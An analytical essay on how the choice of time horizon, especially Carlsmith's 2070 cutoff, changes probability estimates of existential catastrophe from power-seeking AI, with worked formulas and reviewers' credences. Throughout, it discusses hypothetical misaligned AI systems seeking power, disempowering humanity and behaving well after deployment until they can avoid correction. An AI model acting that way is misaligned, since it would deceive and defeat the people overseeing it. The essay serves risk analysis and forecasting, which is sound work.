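# How the Choice of Time Horizon Changes Estimates of Power-Seeking AI Risk

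## The six-premise argument and why it is dated to 2070

Power-seeking AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems with goals their makers did not intend will take and keep power over people because it helps them reach those goals. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about the idea since at least 2008. In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a long report on it, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He broke the worry into six claims, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance that this kind of disaster happens by 2070. The estimate does not cover other kinds of AI disaster or disasters after that year.

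The disaster is an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith defines it more loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Human extinction would qualify, as would a world where people live on but have permanently lost control of it to machines. His argument depends on this loss of control, whether or not anyone survives it.

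Carlsmith's argument is about APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and it carries them out. Its model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

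Carlsmith deliberately set this bar fairly low. An APS system need not match humans at everything, and he warns that some systems over the bar might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. A low bar makes such systems more likely to exist by any given year but makes their existence less likely to lead to catastrophe, so his probabilities for the individual premises depend on his definition and don't transfer neatly to "human-level AI" or "superintelligence".

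### The premises and their credences

Here are the six premises in plain words, all of them under the heading "By 2070", with the probabilities Carlsmith gave them in 2021.

| | Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
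| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Each credence after the first is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier premises are true. The 80% beside premise two, for example, is Carlsmith's probability that there will be strong incentives if APS systems are feasible. Multiplying this by the 65% for premise one gives a 52% probability that both premises are true. Multiplying by the remaining credences gives 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%.

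Premise one describes arrival, the point when building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to when arrival will happen. Carlsmith's 65% for arrival by 2070 comes mainly from his own forecast and his colleagues' work, and the outside figures he lists don't agree very well. Under Ajeya Cotra's model, which extrapolates from the human brain and from trends in machine learning, the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence. Experts surveyed a few years earlier gave a probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. They gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith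 invited readers with other timelines to use their own number.

He is fairly confident, at 80%, that there will be incentives to build systems that can plan and understand the world, since these abilities look useful for running a company or doing research. Most of the remaining 20% is the chance that collections of narrow, specialised programs do such work instead.

Carlsmith gives premise three only 40%. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power wrongly under any conditions, but the premise concerns only the conditions a system meets once people use it. He also expects testing, liability and fear of a backlash to keep many bad systems off the market. The 2070 date has some influence on this credence too, since he notes that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what a system aims at.

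If premise three does hold, he thinks big failures become likely, because developers vary a great deal in caution and the careless ones put pressure on the rest. But he also thinks earlier, smaller accidents should have alerted people by then. The next premise requires much more than a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that has suffered it still has a fair chance of responding effectively before it loses control altogether. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about premise six.

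Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises, such as one caused by a system that falls short of the APS definition. To check how splitting the argument into so many premises affected the result, he redid it with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, and he again reports about 5%. This is weak reassurance because, as he acknowledges, he was already used to the longer version.

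### What the date covers

Carlsmith writes "By 2070" once, above the list, and the date applies to all six premises. Suppose developers can first build APS systems in 2055, they deploy badly aligned ones in 2066, and humanity permanently loses control of the world in 2074. Premise one would be true by 2070 but premise five would not, so the 5% estimate does not cover this scenario.

A reader could understandably mistake 2070 for a deadline on the technology alone, with the catastrophe possible at any time afterward. Where the report discusses timelines, Carlsmith asks only whether APS systems will become feasible before 2070. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk he gave to students in March 2022, he mentions the year when introducing the first premise and does not repeat it for the others.

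The wording of his result rules this out, because he gives the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. His appendix supports the same reading. It restates the argument in reverse, as a list of ways things go well, and under the heading "Before 2070" it includes the claim that misaligned systems do not disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. (He switches between "by" and "before", but the one-year difference doesn't matter here.) He also says that if he learned a premise was false he would be much less worried, "at least for the next half-century". That qualification makes sense if a premise being false is evidence only about the period up to 2070.

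So 2070 is a cutoff date: the catastrophe itself must have happened by then to count towards the probability.

### Why 2070

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he wanted to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims tested. The six premises themselves give no reason to prefer 2070 to 2060 or 2100. In the lecture he told his listeners that they would probably live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed", unless something bad happened first. He returns to this idea in the last sentences of the report, which describe a "disturbingly substantive risk" that "we (or our children)" see humanity lose control.

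This seems a sensible reason for choosing a date, although the test would be a little less conclusive than he suggests, because premise five requires *permanent* disempowerment. People alive in 2070 could see that they had lost control, but they could hardly confirm that nobody would ever regain it.

Carlsmith's reason for choosing 2070 gives no grounds for thinking that the danger ends, or even shrinks, in 2071. He acknowledges that his main arguments don't require anyone to develop the relevant systems within any particular period. If APS systems took until 2150, the case for expecting them to seek power would be much the same. Timelines would still affect the evidence, because we can learn less from present-day systems about machines built a century from now than about machines built ten years from now.

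Carlsmith says that his credences are "for 2070 in particular" and that a later date would raise them. A later date gives slow events more time to happen, and it cannot lower the total probability, since any catastrophe that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Assuming that someone does develop sufficiently advanced systems would also raise the estimate, but for a different reason. It keeps the 2070 deadline and excludes the cases where the systems do not arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith did not say how large either increase would be.

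### The revision and the shorter version

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, still with a cutoff of 2070. He did not give new credences for the premises, so it is unclear whether he now expected APS systems sooner or thought them more dangerous.

If the credence in premise one rises from 65% to 100% and the other five keep their old values, the product is only 7.9%. Earlier arrival therefore could not have raised the product above 10% through that premise alone. Either some of the other credences also rose, or Carlsmith was allowing more for catastrophes outside the six premises.

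Ten months later Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced an edited version less than half as long, for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. He kept the 2070 date. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, copies the argument from the published text and places all six premises under "by 2070". David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of the collection's three editors, notes only two changes of his own, which were to add a label to each premise and drop the conditional wording. Carlsmith's estimate had risen from 5% in April 2021 to above 10% by the time he announced the shorter version.

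Thorstad's second change matters if one wants to put the credences back in. In his version, premise five claims that the problem will grow to the full disempowerment of humanity, without assuming the earlier premises. Carlsmith's 40% is conditional on the first four premises, so it can't serve as the probability of that claim. Multiplying his credences for all five premises gives about 5.4% for the whole chain up to disempowerment.

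### Restating the argument with and without the year

Keeping the 2070 date also leaves the argument open to an objection about timing. Thorstad lists doubt that anyone can build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070 among the ways to resist the argument. Proving that no one can would refute the dated claim but not the general worry. Thorstad's own objection does not depend on the date. He targets instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many different goals that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue it, and argues that its defenders have not shown that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. If he is right, this weakens the argument at every time horizon.

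Rose Hadshar, writing for the research group AI Impacts, removed the 2070 date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) places the arrival of the relevant systems "in the not-too-distant future". This suits her purpose because she was weighing the evidence that AI systems develop unintended goals and seek power in pursuit of them, and that evidence isn't tied to a date. She also gave no probability for the catastrophe, concluding only that it is hard to be very confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

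A less obvious change in Hadshar's version is that it drops the 2070 deadline. In an appendix, she matches Carlsmith's wording to hers line by line, and opposite "By 2070" she puts the claim that developers will build the relevant systems in the not-too-distant future. Her claims about disempowerment and catastrophe have no time limit. A takeover in 2074 by systems from 2055 would fit her argument, and so would one in 2200. She does say that her claims are not identical to his premises. Carlsmith's estimates of 5% and 10% can't be applied to her version, because it includes futures that his excludes.

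A third treatment is *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini. It reports Carlsmith's estimate as more than 10% by 2070 but gives no year in its own argument, which covers why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that might lead to catastrophe and why anyone would deploy such systems. Forecasts of when human-level AI might arrive are in a footnote. This is faithful to Carlsmith's remark that the arguments don't depend on a period. However, the article is less precise about what the estimate covers, calling it the probability of "an AI catastrophe". Carlsmith counted only catastrophes that centre on misaligned power-seeking, which excludes, for example, those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

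## What a probability with a cutoff date measures

People use "AI risk" for three different quantities, and Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 concerns a different one from the undated versions of his argument. Risk by the date is the probability that the catastrophe happens before the cutoff, without assuming that capable systems arrive. Risk given arrival is the probability of catastrophe assuming they do arrive. Eventual risk is the probability that the catastrophe ever happens.

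An estimate of risk given arrival needs a stated period for the catastrophe, such as "by 2070", "within ten years" or "ever", because "given arrival" doesn't specify one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper about slowing AI development, uses a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI in the roughly eighteen months after an AI becomes able to fully automate software engineering. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It isn't tied to a calendar year, so it would be the same whether the eighteen months began in 2027 or 2090.

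Most people are less careful about dates. The popular shorthand is "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on a discussion forum, lists some of its possible meanings: AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, AI kills us within 80 to 200 years, or we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A footnote adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means that AI kills us *ever*. A reader's comment under another copy of the post, *stop talking about p doom*, describes someone who thinks that today's language models won't lead to AGI but that real AGI will be hard to control. That person can consistently think doom is likely before 2100 but unlikely before 2030.

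### One world, several answers

In one possible scenario, building APS systems first becomes feasible in 2065. Companies deploy them, nothing goes badly wrong for a decade, and in 2075 the systems take permanent control. Whether this scenario counts as a catastrophe depends on which probability one means.

| Probability | Arrival in 2065, takeover in 2075 |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2070 | Doesn't count |
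| Catastrophe by 2070, given arrival by 2070 | Doesn't count |
| Catastrophe within five years of arrival, given arrival | Doesn't count |
| Catastrophe at any time, given arrival by 2070 | Counts |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | Counts |
| Catastrophe at any time | Counts |

Assuming arrival by 2070 still leaves this world's catastrophe uncounted if the deadline for the catastrophe stays at 2070. The world satisfies the assumption because the systems arrived in 2065, but humanity is still in charge on the deadline day. It therefore counts as a case where capable systems arrived and no catastrophe followed by the deadline, which lowers the estimated risk given arrival.

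Published estimates differ on whether the catastrophe must happen by the cutoff date. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered $500,000 prizes for analysis that changed its probabilities by enough, gave a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future through losing control of AGI, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. That question sets a date for AGI but none for the catastrophe, so the 2065 world would count. The comparable number from Carlsmith's premises is 7.9%, the product of premises two to six, and there the 2065 world doesn't count. The gap between 15% and 7.9% may come partly from disagreement about how dangerous these systems are and partly from the missing deadline.

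*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists estimates of how likely superintelligent AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, but the estimates have different conditions. Experts in a 2014 survey gave an average chance of 18% that human-level machines would cause one. Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from unaligned AI in the 21st century. Ord's figure has a cutoff and doesn't assume arrival, whereas the experts were judging what the machines would do once they existed. McAleese uses Ord's 10%, which he thinks is reasonable because he assumes superintelligent AI has a high probability of arriving this century. That is a fair defence. The two kinds of estimate are about the same if arrival before the cutoff is nearly certain and the catastrophe follows quickly, but they differ if the chance of arrival is 65%.

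### The formula

McAleese writes that the risk this century depends on how likely the systems are to arrive this century and how likely a catastrophe is to occur afterwards. But with a cutoff date, the length of "afterwards" depends on when the systems arrive. A system that arrives in 2030 has forty years to cause a catastrophe by 2070, while one that arrives in 2069 has one year.

The risk of catastrophe by a cutoff year is the sum of the contributions from each possible arrival year up to the cutoff. Each year's contribution is the chance that capable systems arrive in that year, multiplied by the chance that an arrival then leads to catastrophe by the cutoff. For example, if there is a 2% chance of arrival in 2050, and an arrival in 2050 has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within twenty years, then 2050 contributes 0.2 percentage points to the risk by 2070.

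In symbols, let f(a) be the chance of arrival in year a, and let q(a, s) be the chance that an arrival in year a leads to catastrophe within s years. With a cutoff at T, the years left are T − a, and the risk by the date is

R(T) = Σ f(a) · q(a, T − a), adding over every year a up to T.

This ignores catastrophes from systems that fall short of the APS definition.

His six-premise product looks much simpler than this sum, but it is the same thing. Write F(T) for the chance that arrival has happened by T, which is just all the f(a) up to T added together. Statisticians call this a cumulative probability. Dividing the sum by F(T) turns it into an average, so

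R(T) = F(T) · Q(T), where Q(T) = Σ [f(a) / F(T)] · q(a, T − a).

The weight f(a) / F(T) is the share of the arrival probability that falls in year a, and the weights add up to one. In Carlsmith's estimate, F(2070) is the 65% he assigns to premise one, and Q(2070) is the 7.9% he gets by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the other five premises.

The multiplication is exact, provided that 7.9% is the right average. That figure covers only the danger from APS systems before 2070, averaged over arrival dates that leave anywhere from decades to almost no time. Carlsmith gave no breakdown by year of arrival. Anyone who fills in their own credences for premises two to six has to average over arrival dates somehow, and most people will probably picture one typical date and forget the rest.

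*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a forum post by someone who models complex inference problems and claims no expertise in AI, raises a similar worry. It argues that multiplying down a chain of premises tends to hide causes that several premises share. Its example is the incentive to build AGI, which affects both whether anyone builds it and whether anyone deploys it. The year AGI arrives is another shared cause, since it affects how long people have had to prepare and how long remains before the cutoff. The multiplication is still valid, but shared causes make the conditional credences harder to get right than they look.

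### What the cutoff leaves out

Eventual risk uses the same ingredients without the deadline. The sum runs over every possible year of arrival, and each arrival has unlimited time to lead to catastrophe:

R(∞) = Σ f(a) · q(a, ∞), adding over every year a.

Subtract the risk by the date from this and two pieces are left over:

- Late arrivals: Σ f(a) · q(a, ∞), adding over years a after T. The systems arrive after the cutoff, so any catastrophe they cause comes after it too.
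- Late catastrophes: Σ f(a) · [q(a, ∞) − q(a, T − a)], adding over years a up to T. The systems arrive in time and the catastrophe doesn't.

If AI arrives in 2065 and takes over in 2075, that counts as a late catastrophe, whereas if it arrives in 2080 and takes over in 2081, that counts as a late arrival.

Some estimates include only one of these two pieces. One example is the Future Fund's 15% multiplied by the chance of AGI by 2070. The fund gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so its figure for 2070 should lie between those, and the product between 3% and 9%. That product includes catastrophes after 2070 if AGI arrives by then, but omits any caused by AGI that arrives later. It is neither the risk by 2070 nor the eventual risk, so comparing it directly with Carlsmith's 5% would be a mistake.

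*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* derives several of these quantities from a single Bayesian network, which is a diagram of claims with arrows from each claim to the ones it influences, and a probability for every combination. It gives a 1.68% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Assuming someone has built AGI by 2070, the figures are 5.32% by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100. The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest, although all four reflect the same beliefs.

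If R(2070) is 1.68% and Q(2070) is 5.32%, the formula implies that F(2070), the chance of AGI by 2070, is about 32%. AGI that arrives by 2070 then accounts for 32% of 11.22%, or about 3.5 percentage points of the 6.53% risk by 2100. So between 2070 and 2100, the risk grows by just under 1.9 points from later catastrophes involving AGI that arrived by 2070, and by about 3 points from AGI that arrives after 2070.

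This split relies on the post's wording, which attaches "built by 2070" to both conditional figures. If the author meant 11.22% to assume AGI by 2100, the split is wrong, and the number instead implies a 58% chance of AGI by 2100. Even a careful post that states its conditions can leave a reader unsure which probability it is reporting. The author's margins of error are also very wide (plus or minus 4.32 points on the 6.53%), so the split is useful only for showing how the calculation works.

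### An illustration without a lag

We can't tell from Carlsmith's credences how much the omitted pieces matter for his estimate. The formula needs the whole curve of arrival probabilities, and he gives only one point on it, 65% by 2070. The numbers from here on are an illustration based on assumptions chosen for simplicity, not his forecast.

Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year from 2021 onwards, as long as arrival hasn't happened yet. This yearly chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until events such as death or machine failure. If the hazards over a period add up to a cumulative hazard H, the probability that the event happens in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability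 is below 12% because some of the later hazard falls on cases where the event has already happened.

A 65% probability of arrival by 2070 requires a cumulative hazard of about 1.05. Spread evenly over 49 years, that is about a 2.1% chance of arrival each year.

If every arrival carries the same 7.9% risk of catastrophe, whenever it comes, and the catastrophe follows at once, the risk by any date is 7.9% of the chance of arrival by then. This is roughly what McAleese has in mind when he calls superintelligent AI a "step risk", a spike of danger around one event, rather than a "state risk" such as asteroid strikes, which builds up for as long as people remain exposed.

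| Cutoff | Chance of arrival by then | Risk by the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 33% | 2.6% |
| 2050 | 46% | 3.7% |
| 2070 | 65% | 5.1% |
| 2100 | 82% | 6.4% |
| None | 100% | 7.9% |

Every figure in this table is based on the same opinions about when the systems will arrive and how dangerous they are, so one person could truthfully report 2.6% or 7.9%. The table also gives sizes for the two increases that Carlsmith mentioned without numbers. Moving the cutoff to 2100 adds about 1.3 percentage points to his 5.1%, and assuming the systems will arrive adds about 2.8.

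The 2070 figure here leaves out 2.8 percentage points of risk, all from the possibility that the systems arrive after 2070. This is the 35% chance of a later arrival multiplied by the 7.9% chance of catastrophe given arrival. Because this calculation assumes no lag between arrival and catastrophe, any catastrophe from systems that arrive before the cutoff also happens before it.

### Adding a ten-year lag

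Now suppose that any catastrophe comes exactly ten years after arrival. Some delay is quite plausible. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems could behave well for a long time after deployment, because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk that people will detect and correct them.

Only arrivals by 2060 can then lead to catastrophe by 2070. The chance of arrival by 2060 is about 57%, compared with 65% by 2070. For the risk by 2070 to remain 5.1%, the chance that an arrival leads to catastrophe must be higher than before, at about 9.1% (5.1% divided by 57%). Without a cutoff, every arrival has the ten years it needs to lead to catastrophe, and the constant yearly chance makes arrival certain eventually. The eventual risk is therefore also about 9.1%, up from 7.9%.

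A slower catastrophe implies more risk only if we hold the estimate of 5.1% by 2070 fixed. Arrivals in the 2060s then no longer contribute to that number, so to make up the difference we have to assume that earlier arrivals are more dangerous. If we instead keep the danger of each arrival at 7.9%, the lag lowers the risk by 2070 to about 4.5% and leaves the eventual risk unchanged.

The correct interpretation depends on what Carlsmith had in mind when he chose his credences. All six premises stand under "By 2070", so his 7.9% should already allow for any delay he expected. On that reading, 5.1% stays fixed and a lag raises the eventual risk. The 7.9% is still correct as an average of a 9.1% risk for arrivals up to 2060 and zero risk for arrivals in the following ten years, which come too late to do their damage before the cutoff.

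With the risk by 2070 held at 5.1%, the lag also lowers the risk by 2040 from 2.6% to 1.6% and raises the risk by 2100 from 6.4% to 7.0%. Two people who agree about 2070 can therefore disagree about other dates, and the one with the higher estimate for 2040 can have the lower estimate for 2100.

The eventual risk is 9.1%, of which 5.1 percentage points come from catastrophes by 2070. Another 3.2 points come from AI systems that arrive after 2070, and only 0.8 from systems that arrive by 2070 but cause catastrophe later. This split depends heavily on the lag between arrival and catastrophe. With a thirty-year lag, only arrivals by 2040 could lead to catastrophe by 2070. For the risk by 2070 to stay at 5.1%, an arrival would need to have about a 15% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the eventual risk would have to be three times the risk by 2070.

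### What the constant rate hides

A constant yearly chance of arrival is a convenient assumption, but there is no particular reason to believe it. Carlsmith's credences are compatible with very different arrival curves, as long as they pass through 65% at 2070. If the whole 65% fell before 2040, the risk by 2040 (with no lag) would already be 5.1%. If it all fell in the 2060s, the risk by 2040 would be zero. The range of possible risks is narrower after 2070. If systems that haven't arrived by 2070 never do, the risk stays at 5.1%. If the remaining 35% all falls in the 2070s, the risk reaches 7.9% well before 2100.

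More recent timelines can look very different from the illustration. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That is a different milestone from APS systems, so only the shape of the forecast is relevant here. From 2027 to 2045 the hazard is fairly steady at about 6% a year, nearly three times the rate in the illustration. If the hazard stayed at that level after 2045, the chance of arrival by 2070 would be about 95%. With the same 7.9% danger and no lag, the risk by 2070 would be 7.5%, and later arrivals would add only 0.4 points. A 2070 cutoff therefore omits very little of the risk for someone who has short timelines and expects no lag.

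The constant rate also implies that such systems will eventually arrive, but perhaps nobody will ever build them, because a permanent ban holds or another disaster ends civilisation first. If there is a 10% chance that they never arrive, an eventual risk of 7.9% falls to 7.1%. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, assumed no earlier disaster when it forecast a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". That condition makes the figure slightly higher than the unconditional risk by 2100. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 5%, for example, the unconditional risk would be a little under 24%.

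A different mistake is to apply the constant rate to catastrophe instead of to arrival. A risk of 5.1% over 49 years works out to about 0.11% a year. Extending that rate would put the risk by 2100 at 8.2% rather than 6.4%, and over enough centuries the risk would approach 100%. In the illustration, the risk can't exceed 7.9%, because most arrivals never lead to catastrophe.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what happens after capable systems arrive safely. McAleese expects the total risk to stop rising soon after superintelligent AI arrives, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned system can prevent any others. Gan's model also has a spike in hazard with each advance to a stronger AI model, but it adds a hazard for every month that people keep using a given one. If that monthly hazard never fell to zero, the risk would keep growing with the time allowed,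 with no ceiling below 100%. Gan doesn't draw that conclusion, since his model of the hazard covers only the period of rapid development. Anyone who quotes an eventual risk of 8% or 9% is assuming that the danger fades at some point.

Finally, a risk by a fixed date shrinks as the date approaches. Suppose 2031 comes and nobody can yet build APS systems. On the constant-rate assumption, the chance that they arrive in the remaining 39 years is 57%, so the risk by 2070, without a lag, has dropped from 5.1% to 4.5%. The drop comes only from having ten fewer years left, not from safer systems, and the eventual risk is still 7.9%.

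## How the date separates timelines from misalignment

Without a cutoff date, premise one would be easy to accept. Carlsmith thinks people will probably be able to build agents that rival or exceed human abilities eventually, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or some other disruption stops them. Adding "by 2070" makes the premise a claim about the speed of progress, which people disagree about a great deal. The other five premises assume that the systems have arrived in time, so a reader who expects slower progress can lower the 65% estimate for premise one without changing the others.

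### How much a later date can add

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, given arrival by 2070, is 7.9%. A later cutoff that raises his credence in premise one and changes nothing else can raise his overall estimate to at most 7.9%, which is 1.54 times his estimate for 2070.

The 1.54 is 1 divided by 0.65, so it doesn't depend on how dangerous he thinks the systems are. By the same rule, someone who gives premise one 90% can raise their estimate by at most 11% with a later cutoff (from 10% to 11.1%, for example), while someone who gives it 10% could multiply theirs by ten. An earlier cutoff has no matching limit and can reduce premise one, and the whole product with it, to almost nothing.

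This ceiling helps check whether someone's estimates for two dates are consistent. If a person shares Carlsmith's timelines and gives 5% by 2070 but 20% by 2100, the extra time for systems to arrive can't account for the difference. They must also think that later arrivals are more dangerous, or that catastrophes often happen long after arrival. Even a ten-year lag can push the later estimate above the ceiling. In the earlier illustration, it led to an eventual risk of 9.1%, nearly 1.8 times the risk by 2070.

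### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review a draft of the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of the reviews, with a table of the probabilities, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so the answers weren't all given at the same time.

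The reviewers worked from Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form that puts "By 2070" before the claim about incentives as well as the one about timelines.

In the table below, the columns numbered 1 to 6 are the premises. The last column, which is not in Carlsmith's original table, divides each person's overall estimate by their credence in premise one. It uses unrounded figures where the overall estimate is the product of the premises.

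| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Risk by 2070 | Risk given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77% | about 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 46% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | 17% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 16% |
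| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 7.9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
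| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Some of these rows are hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he worried that multiplying through many stages makes the answer too low. His credences for premises two to six imply a 57% risk given arrival, while his overall figure implies 84%. The 84% would be too high if some of his 65% came from systems that fall short of the APS definition. Carlsmith suspects that the anonymous computer scientist misread premise six.

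Lifland gave premise one the same 65% as Carlsmith, so timelines contribute nothing to the gap between Lifland's 30% and Carlsmith's 5%. Lifland's risk given arrival is about 46%, nearly six times Carlsmith's. Most of that difference comes from two premises. He doubled premise five, that the power-seeking grows until humanity has permanently lost control, and nearly doubled premise three, about the difficulty of building safe systems. If the cutoff changed but they still agreed about arrival and kept their other credences, Lifland's estimate would still be about six times Carlsmith's.

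David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070 but a 17% chance of disaster if they came. The engineer thought the systems were 90% likely to come and only 2.5% likely to cause a disaster. If both became certain of arrival and changed nothing else, their estimates would go to 17% and 2.5%. Wallace looks less worried than Carlsmith if one compares their risks by 2070, and more than twice as worried if one compares their risks given arrival. (He gave no number for premise six, so his 17% is strictly the chance of permanent disempowerment.)

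Timelines appear to explain much less of the spread in estimates than views of the danger do. If everyone uses Carlsmith's 7.9% for the danger given premise one but keeps their own timeline, the estimates range from 0.8% for Wallace to about 7.8% for the computer scientist. If everyone instead uses Carlsmith's 65% for premise one but keeps their own view of the danger, the estimates range from nearly zero to 59%.

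Taking logarithms gives a more exact answer, because it turns the product of premise one and the risk given arrival into a sum, and the variation in a sum can be divided between its parts. Differences over premise one account for about a quarter of the variation among ten of the reviewers, leaving out David Thorstad and the computer scientist, whose tiny numbers would swamp the rest. With those two included, timelines explain none of it, since both thought arrival likely and the danger negligible. The exact fraction doesn't mean much, because there are only ten reviewers and Carlsmith's employer picked them. But it's fairly clear that they disagree much more about what happens after arrival than about when it comes. The superforecasters who reviewed the report later fit the pattern too. They gave premise one 80%, more than Carlsmith did, and still arrived at an overall risk of 1%, according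 to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

Ben Garfinkel has longer timelines than Carlsmith, which cut the estimate roughly in half, and more doubts about misalignment, which cut it by a further factor of nearly six. In his answers on the Open Philanthropy form, he objects to describing AI systems in terms of their "objectives" because this makes harmless behaviour sound harder to produce than it may be. A human couch potato makes plans, such as considering the gym and deciding to stay in, and understands the world well enough to count as strategically aware. Yet he doesn't try to take over the world, and nobody had to balance his desires precisely to make him harmless.

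Carlsmith replied that the real problem is to build something equally harmless that also outperforms people at science, engineering and military strategy, though he admitted that some excellent scientists are a bit like couch potatoes. The two could have had the same exchange with a cutoff of 2040 or 2200, because none of it depends on the year. The date is useful mainly because it separates such arguments from the argument about timelines.

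Some reviewers found the two subjects harder to separate. Wallace suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to make APS systems at all. If he is right, the discoveries that make premise one true would also make premise three less likely.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, used Carlsmith's shorter three-premise version and gave the premises roughly 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. That leaves a 23% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070, and 15 of those 23 points are the chance that the systems don't arrive in time. By the ceiling rule, a later cutoff could raise his 77% to about 90%, the product of the other two premises. But when Carlsmith asked how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, Soares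 answered that he would give humanity much better odds. Raising only the first premise would therefore overstate his estimate for later dates.

### Feasible is not the same as built

Premises one to three can all be true by 2070 even if no APS system exists, because they concern only whether people could build one, whether they would have reason to, and how hard it would be to make it safe. Only premise four refers to real systems ("Some deployed APS systems").

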